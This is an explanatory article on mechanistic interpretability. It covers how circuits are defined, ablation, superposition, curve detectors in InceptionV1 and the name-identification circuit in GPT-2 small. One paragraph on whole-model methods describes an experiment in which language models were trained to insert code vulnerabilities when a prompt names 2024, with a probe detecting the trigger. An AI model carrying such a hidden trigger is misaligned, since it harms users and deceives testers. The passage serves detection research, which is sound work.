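# What counts as a circuit in a neural network, and how studying circuits differs from studying the whole model

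## What is inside a neural network, and what are the two ways of explaining it?

A neural network is a long calculation that turns one list of numbers into another. An image classifier turns the pixels of a photograph into a score for each kind of object the photograph might show. A language model turns text into a score for each word that might come next. A circuit is a part of such a calculation that researchers claim does one identifiable job, such as detecting cars. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that looks for circuits, tries to explain how networks arrive at their outputs.

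The field exists because nobody writes these calculations by hand. Engineers choose the network's design and training procedure, and training adjusts the numbers inside the network, often billions of them, until the outputs are good. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Anyone with a copy of the finished network can inspect every number in it and still have little idea why it works.

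### Neurons, weights and layers

Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, describe a neuron as a single unit that takes inputs from several other units and outputs one number. To compute this number, called the neuron's activation, the network multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the total through a simple function. Increasing an input raises the total if its weight is positive and lowers it if its weight is negative. The function is often ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose a neuron with ReLU has two inputs, with weights of 2 and −1. Inputs of 3 and 1 give 6 − 1 = 5, so the activation is 5. Inputs of 1 and 4 give 2 − 4 = −2, so the activation is 0.

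In the simplest designs, neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its inputs. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with each new input to the network.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that launched circuits as a research programme, describes an example from the image classifier InceptionV1. One neuron in a middle layer activates strongly when part of the picture shows a car. Its inputs come from earlier neurons that detect wheels and windows. Its weights, which no engineer set by hand, favour wheels at the bottom of the patch of image it covers and windows at the top.

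### The transformer

Most research on circuits now concerns language models, and nearly all of those use a design called the transformer. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. A stack of layers then processes these lists. The stack usually has 12 to 96 layers or more, according to *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). Each layer contains several attention heads, which run in parallel, followed by one multilayer perceptron (MLP) block.

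Attention heads move information from earlier words to later ones. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate why this is useful with the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired." Here "it" means the chicken, but if the last word were "wide", it would mean the road. When the model processes "it", it does not yet have that last word as input, so it helps to have information about both the chicken and the road at that position. A head moves this information in three steps. First, it computes a "query" vector for the current position and a "key" vector for that position and every earlier one. Next, it compares the query with each key and converts the results into proportions that sum to 1. Finally, it takes a third vector, the "value", from each position and adds the values together in those proportions. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer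 Circuits*, stress that the queries and keys determine where the information comes from, while the values determine what the head moves, and that these are two separate operations.

An MLP block processes each position separately, using a large set of neurons of the kind described above. In the original transformer, each block had 2,048 of these neurons, working on a vector of 512 numbers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates how attention heads and MLP blocks divide the work. Once a head has brought "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" together at one position, an MLP block can combine them into the idea of the Golden Gate Bridge.

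What ties the parts together is the residual stream, a running vector at each text position. Every head and every MLP block reads from this vector and adds its own output back in. At any depth, therefore, the stream is just a sum:

residual stream = token embedding + outputs of all heads so far + outputs of all MLP blocks so far

The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each read, which researchers usually fold into the neighbouring weights. After the last layer, another weight matrix converts the final vector into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits get a higher probability of coming next.

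### Drawing the calculation as a graph

Three parts of a transformer run in this order: an attention head A, the MLP block B in the same layer, and the MLP block C in the next layer. The stream's starting value is x.

- A reads x and adds its output, a. The stream now holds x + a.
- B reads x + a and adds b. The stream now holds x + a + b.
- C reads x + a + b.

We can draw these parts as a computation graph, with a node for each part and an arrow wherever one part's output feeds into another. There are three arrows: A to B, B to C, and A to C. The arrow from A to C is there because a is still in the sum that C takes as input. If each part passed its result only to the next one, there would be only two arrows. This is a directed acyclic graph, which means that every arrow has a direction and no path leads back to where it started.

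The residual stream makes transformers quite different from InceptionV1, which Olah and colleagues drew with edges only between adjacent layers. In a transformer, an output stays in the stream unless a later part cancels it, so a part in layer 2 can feed directly into a part in layer 40. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so they cannot feed each other.

An arrow shows only that one part can influence another. The stream may have thousands of dimensions, and a single head often works with 64 or 128 of them, so two heads can write to separate portions and never interact. To measure the direct connection between two parts, Elhage and colleagues multiply the earlier part's output weights by the later part's input weights. They call the product a virtual weight. If it is close to zero, the earlier part has little direct effect on the later one.

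These graphs get large quickly. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studies five fairly small language models. With heads and MLP blocks as the nodes, their graphs have between 234 and 1,188 nodes. The smallest graph belongs to Google's Gemma 2 2B, whose 26 layers each contain eight heads and one MLP block. Drawing an arrow from each part to every later part it can reach gives this graph 26,533 arrows. With individual MLP neurons as the nodes, the five models have between 229,376 and 350,208 nodes. The researcher decides how finely to divide the network, and the graph looks very different depending on that choice.

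### Features, polysemantic neurons and superposition

To describe what the nodes and arrows mean, researchers use the idea of a feature, a property of the input that the network represents, such as "contains a wheel" or "is in French". They have not settled on a definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three: any function of the input, any property a human would understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They preferred the last, but admitted that it is slightly circular. Researchers usually assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, meaning a particular mixture of neurons. If the direction is 0.6 of one neuron and 0.8 of another, the strength of the feature is 0.6 times the first activation plus 0.8 times the second. Sometimes the direction is a single neuron,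 as with the car detector.

Neurons often respond to several seemingly unrelated things, and such neurons are called polysemantic. The standard example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues saw polysemantic neurons as a serious obstacle to interpreting circuits. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and we can't tell from the weight alone which of them matter.

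The leading hypothesis about why this happens is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by having features share neurons. Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition can occur, using a tiny network that had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) on each of its neighbours. This false signal, called interference, does little harm as long as the features seldom occur together. Large networks have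 room for far more features, because the number of directions at *almost* right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, n, even though only n directions can be at exact right angles.

It is unclear whether full-sized language models work this way. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis, and note that polysemantic neurons can arise without it. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Cammarata, who co-wrote the 2020 essay, goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, and now argues that the field misread its classic examples from InceptionV1 and that most neurons are readable after all.

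### Switching parts off

A part may be active without being important, and the basic way to test its importance is ablation. The researcher replaces the part's output with something uninformative, such as zero or an average, lets the rest of the calculation run as usual, and looks at how the final output changes. In the three-part example, ablating A with zero removes a from the sum that C receives. It also changes B's input, and hence b. The experiment therefore measures A's influence along all routes at once, and does not by itself show which route matters.

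Ablation can do surprisingly little damage. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ablated the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B ran. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. But removing enough of any network will damage it, so Li and Subramani compare each ablation with a control in which they remove the same number and type of parts, chosen at random. Damage counts as evidence about the parts being tested only if it exceeds the damage from the control.

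### Explaining a part and explaining the whole

In 2020 Olah and colleagues complained that most interpretability work "aims to give simple explanations of an entire neural network's behavior". They proposed studying small subgraphs instead, down to individual weights. One such local claim is that wheel and window detectors drive a certain car neuron in InceptionV1. This can be true whatever the rest of the network is doing, but it doesn't explain how the network recognises dogs, or show whether it has other ways of recognising cars.

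Whole-model analysis makes claims about the full network, but people use the idea in three senses that are worth keeping apart.

One kind of explanation is the simple summary that Olah and colleagues had in mind. For instance, some researchers have concluded that image classifiers rely mainly on texture. If that is right, we can predict a good deal about how a network will behave on new pictures from a single sentence. But the summary doesn't describe a mechanism, and a network could fit it overall while departing from it in many particular cases.

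A complete account is far more demanding because it must cover what every part does and how the parts combine to produce everything the network does. This is easy for a small enough network. Elhage and colleagues (2021) consider a transformer with no layers, which converts a token into its embedding and the embedding straight into logits. Such a model can at best learn which token tends to follow which ("Barack" is often followed by "Obama"), so one table of scores describes it fully. Real language models have dozens of layers, and a complete account of one would have to include every node and arrow in graphs like those above. Barez and colleagues call the pursuit of such an account "ambitious" interpretability.

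The other way of explaining a network is to treat it as one unit, without dividing it into working parts. Benchmarks and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, do this by examining outputs. Other methods use the overall activations. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who tried only 2023 prompts would see nothing wrong. But a probe, which is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, could detect almost perfectly whether the hidden trigger was active, without identifying which parts of the network produced the insecure code.

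The division between part and whole also differs from the more familiar one between looking inside a network and testing it from outside, because a probe looks inside but still treats the network as a unit. A complete account of a network would use much the same tools as circuit analysis, applied to every part of it. Explaining one circuit is a smaller piece of that job, so it is easier than explaining the whole model completely. Running benchmarks is also a way to study the whole model, but it is a different job and usually takes less work than analyzing a circuit.

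## What counts as a circuit?

Since 2020, researchers have used the word "circuit" in several senses. In all of them, a circuit is a piece of a network's computation, but early work identified circuits by looking at weights, while most recent work looks at performance on a chosen task.

### From weights to behaviour

Olah and colleagues defined a circuit as a subgraph whose nodes are neurons or directions, with weighted edges between nodes in adjacent layers. An edge between two neurons has the weight learned in training. For an edge to or from a direction, the weight is a weighted sum of learned weights. Suppose a direction is 0.6 of one neuron and 0.8 of another, and these neurons feed a third with weights of 2 and 1. The edge from the direction to the third neuron then has a weight of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.

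The circuits Olah and colleagues studied often had fewer than a dozen features, though they allowed for much larger ones. Their definition doesn't mention a task or a set of inputs, so the car neuron, the wheel and window detectors that feed it, and the weights between them make up a circuit whatever picture the network is processing. Deciding where a circuit stops takes judgement, however. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 get most of their input from simpler curve and line detectors, but they also have many small connections that Olah and colleagues left out.

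Transformers need different treatment, because attention heads read from and write to a residual stream whose individual dimensions have no special meaning. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues got round this by multiplying weight matrices together until both ends of the calculation were tokens, which people can read. They worked with very small transformers that had attention heads but no MLP blocks. In a model with one layer, each head gives two products:

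query-key (QK) circuit = W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E

output-value (OV) circuit = W_U W_O W_V W_E

Here W_E turns tokens into embeddings, and W_Q, W_K and W_V produce the head's queries, keys and values. W_O writes the head's result into the residual stream, and W_U turns the stream into logits. Each product is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The QK table contains scores for how strongly the head attends from one token to another. The OV table shows how attending to a token changes the logit of every possible next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries. A circuit of this kind covers everything that one head can do with any pair of tokens, apart from the effects of their position, so it is not a small group of features.

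The meaning now common in research on language models comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* by Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022). They gave GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The model correctly supplies "Mary", and they identified 26 attention heads that are mainly responsible for this behavior. They defined a circuit as a subgraph "responsible for some behavior", and noted that theirs was coarser than the circuits of 2020 because its nodes were whole heads. They also started from something the model does on one kind of sentence and looked for the parts that produce it, whereas Olah and colleagues had typically started from a feature and examined the weights leading into it.

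*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) described the general procedure for finding a circuit. Researchers choose a behaviour, a dataset that brings it out and a way to score it. They then decide how finely to divide the network, and remove as many parts and connections as they can without losing the behaviour.

A stricter version appeared a year later in *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024), which criticised earlier circuits for failing to be both accurate and simple. It introduced DiscoGP, which removes individual weights as well as the connections between parts, and it called what remains a "sheaf". According to *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026), DiscoGP searches for a small subnetwork that reproduces the model's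 behaviour on a task, and whose removal leaves a network that does the task badly. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls the requirement to reproduce the model's behaviour "standalone fidelity". In that paper's own tests, every connection outside the subgraph contributes zero, so the subgraph has to do the task without the rest of the network.

### The modern definition and its choices

Stated formally, a claim about a circuit in the modern sense has five ingredients:

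- a computation graph G = (V, E), with nodes V and edges E
- a subgraph C, which contains some of those nodes and edges
- a task distribution D, the set of inputs on which the behaviour is defined
- a metric, which scores the network's output on the task
- a replacement rule, which supplies a value for everything outside C.

To compute the circuit's output C(x) on an input x, we run the network on x but overwrite every edge outside C with a value from the replacement rule. The subgraph is a circuit for the behaviour if C(x) does about as well as G(x) on the metric, averaged over D, and C is much smaller than G. We need the size condition because the full network always reproduces its own behaviour perfectly. There is no agreed limit on the size of C. For a task that involves comparing years, Conmy and colleagues kept 68 of GPT-2 small's 32,000 edges, or about 0.2%. *Finding Transformer Circuits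 with Edge Pruning* (2024) describes two circuits that leave out more than 99.96% of a model's edges and still match its performance.

A made-up network shows how much the other choices matter. It has three parts, P, Q and S, with outputs p, q and s. The network outputs "yes" if p + q + s − 5 is positive and "no" otherwise. On our task, p is always 5. When the right answer is "yes", q is 1 and s is 0.3. When it is "no", q is −1 and s is −0.3. The total is therefore 1.3 when the right answer is "yes" and −1.3 when it is "no", so the full network is always right.

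- **Replacement rule.** If we replace p with zero, the network answers "no" to everything, so P has to be in the circuit. If we replace p with its average, which is 5, nothing changes and we can leave P out.
- **Metric.** If we count right answers, we can leave S out, because the scores of 1 and −1 still have the correct signs. (We could also keep S and leave out Q.) If we measure the size of the score, leaving out S costs almost a quarter of it.
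- **Task distribution.** Suppose we add French sentences to the task, and p is 3 on those. The average is no longer a good substitute for p, so P belongs in the circuit after all.
- **Graph.** If we treat Q and S as a single node, we can't leave out one and keep the other.

The same choices matter in real networks. Wang and colleagues found that replacing outputs with zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts rely on the usual value of an earlier part's output. They instead used averages over sentences with three unrelated names, so that no name appeared twice. Such an average keeps the information that a head is outputting a name but removes the information about which name it is. Their 26 heads therefore account for the choice between the names, while the rest of the network still supplies whatever is constant across the sentences. A subgraph that must work with zeros everywhere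 else has to supply this constant information too, so it may need parts that Wang and colleagues could leave out.

Replacing activations with zeros sometimes works better, though. Conmy and colleagues tested their search method on two tiny transformers built to run a known program, so they could check the results. The method did poorly when they replaced activations with values from other inputs, but recovered the circuit perfectly when they used zeros. The metric also mattered. On the task with Mary and John, the method did worse with the logit difference (the score for the right name minus the score for the wrong one) than with a comparison of the model's full set of next-word probabilities.

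The choice of graph affects what a circuit contains and how large it appears. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so the circuit's 26 heads make up 18% of them. Wang and colleagues counted each head separately at each position in the sentence, which lowers the figure to 1.1%. They also left every MLP block running. The model could still do the task when they knocked out any one block after the first, but not when they knocked out all of those blocks together. The circuit therefore includes only attention heads, although the model also needs MLP blocks to complete the sentence.

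*Optimal Ablation For Interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes the task distribution as an "interpretable human-curated distribution" of inputs and labels. A person has to decide which inputs belong together as one task, and Wang and colleagues did so by writing 15 sentence templates.

### Circuits read from weights and circuits found on tasks

These definitions contain two ideas that people often confuse. A weight-based circuit is a mechanism researchers read from the network's parameters. A task-based circuit is a set of parts that matter on chosen inputs. The online forum thread *What is a circuit?* opens with much the same puzzle: in practice, researchers find circuits by ablating parts of a network on a task, but it seems more natural to think of a circuit as a sequence of operations on features.

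A weight-based circuit is present on every input, including untested ones, because the parameters stay fixed after training. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a head that makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in", and "bay" more likely after "keep … at". The QK table determines only how strongly the head attends from "in" or "at" back to "keep", and the OV table determines only which words become more likely when it does. The head must therefore also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. We can deduce this mistake from the weights without running the model.

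A task-based circuit comes with no such guarantee. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence to their prompts so that both names appeared twice, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from less than 1%. Some heads in the circuit attended to words in a pattern that the original sentences never produced and the analysis did not cover. Researchers accept this limit for practical reasons. Conmy and colleagues note that others had fully explained what a few small models do on the kind of input they were trained on, but that this was out of reach for language models in 2023, so people studied one task at a time.

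A description of part of a network based on its weights can differ from one based on what it does in a particular task, and knowing the first is not enough to work out the second. Elhage and colleagues found "induction heads", which continue repeated sequences: if A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, the head attends to B and makes it more likely to come next. Two heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit do this on random sequences of tokens. But in the sentences about Mary and John, their output gives later heads the position where the repeated name first appeared. Wang and colleagues did not work out how this happens, and said they lacked the time to do the weight-level checks needed to confirm that these heads use the mechanism Elhage and colleagues described.

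Weight-based circuits also depend partly on inputs. To call a neuron a wheel detector, researchers have to check which pictures activate it, and Olah and colleagues admitted that even their best-studied neurons might occasionally respond to something else. Weights also get harder to read as networks get deeper. In a two-layer transformer, where a second-layer head attends depends on what information the first-layer heads have moved. Elhage and colleagues suggest running the model once to record where every head attends, then again with those patterns held fixed. In the second run, the logits depend linearly on the tokens, but the fixed patterns come from one input. Small weights can also mislead, since a head may have zero weight for a job only because another head already does it.

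### Does a circuit need an explanation?

Wang and colleagues are not quite consistent about whether a circuit must be understandable. They describe their method as a search for a subgraph that is both "human-understandable" and responsible for the task, but their formal definition omits the first condition. Conmy and colleagues are clearer that a researcher has found a circuit once they have isolated the subgraph, and works out what its parts do afterwards. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, call finding "human-understandable circuits" a central goal of the field, which suggests that a circuit need not be understandable to count as one.

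It makes sense to define a circuit without requiring that anyone understand it, because understanding depends on the researcher as well as the network. Olah and colleagues were at first confused by a family of neurons that respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smooth areas on the other. Later the neurons seemed simple to them, and probably useful for finding the edges of objects against a blurred background. If the definition required understanding, the neurons and their connections would have become a circuit only at that point, even though the weights hadn't changed.

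A readable explanation is also weak evidence that the circuit is real. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that several popular interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even for networks that have random weights and so have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent signs of social emotion in a dead fish.

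Still, we learn little from a list of nodes and edges alone. The 68 edges that Conmy and colleagues kept help GPT-2 small complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. We learn more from the earlier study they were reproducing, which found that some early parts respond to the "17" and some later ones raise the logits of larger numbers. It seems best to treat "these parts produce the behaviour" and "this is how they do it" as separate claims, since researchers can have good evidence for one without the other.

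### Features, modules, pruned networks and Boolean circuits

A feature is something the network represents, while a circuit is how it computes something. Features can be the nodes of a circuit, as in the 2020 definition, but a curve feature on its own is not a circuit.

Circuits can overlap much more than what engineers call modules, which are parts that each have their own job and few connections to anything else. The curve detectors in InceptionV1, for example, belong to the circuits for circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes, because they feed the later neurons that detect each of these. Removing the circuit for circles would therefore damage the others.

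Pruning means deleting weights from a network, often so that it takes less compute to run. A pruned network only has to perform well, but calling it a circuit also implies that the original network used these parts in this way. That can be false even when the pruned network performs well. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites earlier experiments in which researchers got good performance even from image models with random weights by choosing which parts to switch off. Those models had no ability to uncover, so the search must have created it. The post argues that the circuits Gao and colleagues extracted may have a similar problem. DiscoGP requires the network to do badly once the circuit is removed, but this doesn't rule out the problem, because the rest of a random network would do badly anyway.

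In complexity theory, which studies how much computation different problems need, "circuit" has an older, exact meaning. A Boolean circuit is a set of AND, OR and NOT gates that operate on true and false values. *Embedding boolean circuits in a neural network* (Benson, 2026) explains that neurons can serve as gates. If the inputs A and B are each 0 (false) or 1 (true), a neuron that fires when A + B − 1.5 is above zero computes AND, because two true inputs give 0.5 but one gives −0.5. Changing 1.5 to 0.5 gives OR, and a neuron that fires when 0.5 − A is above zero computes NOT.

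Olah and colleagues found circuits in InceptionV1 that implement simple logic of this kind over visual features. But the gates and wires of a Boolean circuit fully determine its output for every input, so nobody has to choose a task distribution or decide what to do with the parts outside the circuit. Trained neurons also rarely output clean zeros and ones, so to connect a Boolean circuit to a language model, Benson has to pick an activation threshold above which a neuron counts as "true".

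### Is the definition precise enough?

*Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026), an essay posted in November, argues that the field still lacks a clear account of what computation in a neural network consists of. The author set out to reconcile circuits with gradient descent, the training procedure that repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors. One approach is "circuit Darwinism", which treats circuits as the units that training selects, somewhat as evolution selects organisms. The author came to believe that this picture takes the hard part for granted, because its predictions depend heavily on what exactly a circuit and its environment are, and the obvious answers don't seem consistent with one another.

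The task-based definition doesn't solve this problem, because it relies on inputs that a researcher picks after training. GPT-2 small was never trained on Wang and colleagues' 15 templates as a separate task. If circuits are things that training builds and destroys, their boundaries ought to come from the network and its training, not from the researcher's choice of sentences. The essay sketches a possible approach, looking for parts that training selects together, but calls it incomplete.

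The definition works fairly well for more modest purposes. Once researchers have stated their graph, task, metric and replacement rule, anyone with a copy of the model can check whether 26 heads are enough to perform the task. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test such findings against explicit rival hypotheses and to report how uncertain they are, and researchers can do both without a definition that covers every use of the word "circuit". Olah and colleagues called their three founding claims deliberately speculative, and thought it useful to state a strong claim even if it might prove false. They compared these claims to three that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Schwann's third claim, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly mistaken, but the other two are still part of cell theory.

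Some of the choices may also become less arbitrary. If Cammarata is right that most individual neurons are readable, then neurons are the natural nodes for a circuit, but researchers would still have to choose the inputs and the replacement rule. The criticism matters most to anyone who wants to count circuits or know whether two networks contain the same one. In *What is a circuit?*, the original poster asks whether anyone could list all the circuits in a network, even with unlimited computing power. One commenter doubts that circuits describe reality well enough for that. Such a list would need boundaries that stay the same when the researcher changes the task, and the task-based definition doesn't provide them.

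## What does a circuit look like when it is worked out in full?

Two early cases show what a detailed account of a circuit involves. One is the family of curve detectors in InceptionV1, which researchers worked out mainly from the weights and published in instalments in 2020 and 2021. The other is the circuit of 26 attention heads, published in 2022, that lets GPT-2 small choose "Mary" over "John". Both accounts describe individual neurons or heads, and both are still incomplete.

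### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

The curve circuit leads to ten neurons in a layer called 3b. They respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at its own orientation, so one might respond to an arch and another to a bowl shape. Before studying the weights, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) checked in *Curve Detectors* that these neurons detect curves. Cammarata labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly they activated one of the neurons, and the labels matched the activations well. The researchers also drew artificial curves, some of which raised the neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average.

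The simpler line and curve detectors that feed these neurons are in the previous layer, 3a. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies the same weights at every position in the image. Each layer therefore has a copy of each of its detectors at every position, and a neuron in 3b takes input from a 5×5 patch of copies of each 3a detector. The connection from one 3a detector to one 3b neuron is a grid of 25 weights, which we can view as a small picture.

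Olah and colleagues found that when the early and late detectors have matching orientations, the positive weights in this grid trace out the curve itself. At each point along the curve, the late neuron gets a boost if there is a small piece of curve at roughly the right angle. When the early detector has the opposite orientation, the weights along the curve are negative. A simplified version for a late neuron that detects arches, with invented numbers, looks like this:

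```
from early arch detectors     from early bowl detectors
  0   0   0   0   0             0   0   0   0   0
  0   1   1   1   0             0  -1  -1  -1   0
  1   0   0   0   1            -1   0   0   0  -1
  0   0   0   0   0             0   0   0   0   0
  0   0   0   0   0             0   0   0   0   0
```

If the picture contains an arch in this position, the early arch detectors fire at all five marked places. At a strength of 1 each, they give the late neuron a total of 5. If the picture instead contains a bowl, which crosses the arch's path at only two places, the early arch detectors might respond weakly there, at 0.3 each, and add 0.6. But the early bowl detectors fire at full strength in the same two places and subtract 2, so the total is −1.4, which ReLU turns into zero. This may be why the detectors in 3a respond weakly to curves facing the wrong way, while those in 3b don't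 respond to them.

The same pattern recurs at other angles, with the grid of weights rotated to match. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) shows this for four curve detectors spaced 90 degrees apart, chosen partly because their weights were clean. The grids are also slightly idealised, because the researchers multiplied together the weights of the connection's two stages and ignored the ReLU between them.

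### Building the curve detectors by hand

Weights can look meaningful to someone who already expects to see a curve. A tougher test is to build a network from the supposed algorithm and see whether it detects curves. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) did this in *Curve Circuits*. One of them set the weights without looking at the original network, according to Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter. The hand-built network starts with Gabor filters, which detect edges and fine stripes at a particular angle. It combines these into rough lines, then into better lines and early curves, and finally into full curve detectors.

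*An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) describes hundreds of neurons across five layers, and a small Python program fills in their weights. Shah puts the total at around 50,000 parameters. Nobody had to study each parameter separately, because many of the neurons are rotated copies of one another. Shah estimates that this symmetry reduces the amount to understand by a factor of about 50.

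When the researchers showed both networks artificial curves, the hand-built neurons responded much like the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. Unlike the natural neurons, though, they didn't cope with varied colours and textures.

This is good evidence that the researchers had understood a working method of detecting curves, since a badly mistaken account would probably have produced a network that failed. It is weaker evidence that the original neurons do nothing else. Olah and colleagues did not know what the many small connections they left out were for. Those connections might help with colour and texture, matter only for rare pictures, or do very little, and a rebuilt network that works without them doesn't show which.

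The family of ten also covers some orientations poorly. *Curve Detectors* partly explained these gaps by pointing to "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves at two quite different orientations. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, drawn from a larger set. Some of these features were curve detectors that filled the gaps. One double curve neuron split mainly into two ordinary curve features and a leftover double curve feature, which shrank as Gorton increased the pressure to use few features at once.

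Gorton calls this a very early report and gives examples rather than a systematic survey. Still, the original team's list of curve detectors was probably incomplete, even though they spent months on the curve family after expecting it to take a week.

### The task with Mary and John, and how to score it

The second case is the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Wang and colleagues call it indirect object identification (IOI), because Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives the drink. A simple rule solves it: find the names, discard any that appears twice, and output the one left.

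They mostly scored the model by its logit difference, the right name's logit minus the wrong one's. If "Mary" gets 15 and "John" gets 12, the difference is 3. The model turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them, so a difference of 3 makes "Mary" about 20 times as probable as "John" (e³ ≈ 20). A difference of 0 makes them equally probable, and a negative one means the model favours "John".

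Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. It favoured the right name over the other 99.3% of the time. Yet the right name's average probability was only 49%, because other words, such as "the" or "his", can also follow "gave a drink to". The logit difference doesn't depend on those other words, and it doesn't change when a head raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally, so it measures only the choice between the two names.

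An average can hide sentences on which the model does poorly, though. *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* reports an average logit difference of just 0.018 on sentences in which Lisa gives something to Katie, which means the model is close to guessing on them.

### Following the names through GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. To test whether one head directly affected a later part, they ran the model on the original sentence but replaced what the head sent to that part with the head's output from a sentence with three unrelated names. If the logit difference fell sharply, the connection mattered.

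The circuit first detects that "John" has appeared before. Duplicate-token heads at the second "John" attend back to the first one and pass on its position. Induction heads get much the same information in two steps. First, previous-token heads record at "went" that the word before it was "John". Then the induction heads at the second "John" use this record to find "went", and their output indicates where the first "John" was.

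This information must reach the end of the sentence, where the model predicts the next word. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) move it there. At the final "to", they attend mostly to the second "John" and write information from that position into the residual stream. This changes the queries of the name-mover heads, which would otherwise attend more to "John". The name movers then attend mainly to "Mary", with an average attention of 0.59, and copy that name to the output. They also copy other names. When Wang and colleagues put a name through one of these heads on its own, that name was among the head's top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

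| Class | Heads | Layers (0–11) | Active at | Attends mainly to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 3 | 0, 3 | second "John" | first "John" |
| Previous-token | 2 | 2, 4 | "went" | first "John" |
| Induction | 4 | 5, 6 | second "John" | "went" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | 7, 8 | final "to" | second "John" |
| Name-mover | 3 | 9, 10 | final "to" | "Mary" |
| Negative name-mover | 2 | 10, 11 | final "to" | "Mary" |
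| Backup name-mover | 8 | 9–11 | final "to" | varies |

The S-inhibition heads pass on both the name to avoid and its position, but the position matters more. Wang and colleagues separated the two by copying in the heads' outputs from altered sentences. For example, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" still repeats "John", but the first "John" is now where "Mary" used to be. Copying in the S-inhibition outputs from that sentence lowered the logit difference on the original from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model favoured "John". When the position was right but the name was random, the difference fell only to 2.45. The position seems to be relative, because adding text at the start of the sentence made almost no difference.

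### Negative heads and backup heads

The two negative name-mover heads attend to names and lower their logits, which is the opposite of what the task seems to require. Removing both from the circuit raises its logit difference from about 3.1 to 4.07. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads prevent overconfident predictions, which would limit the training loss when the model is wrong. *Copy Suppression* (2023) later found that what the negative heads do in this task depends entirely on the name movers. The negative heads lower the logit of a name that earlier heads have already raised, so they have less effect when the name movers are missing.

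Wang and colleagues found the backup heads when they knocked out all three name movers. They expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which had barely affected the output before, were now supplying the name. The researchers picked the eight with the largest effects and called them backup name movers. Four behave much like ordinary name movers, two attend equally to both names, and the other two attend more to "John". Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the cutoff for including a head was arbitrary.

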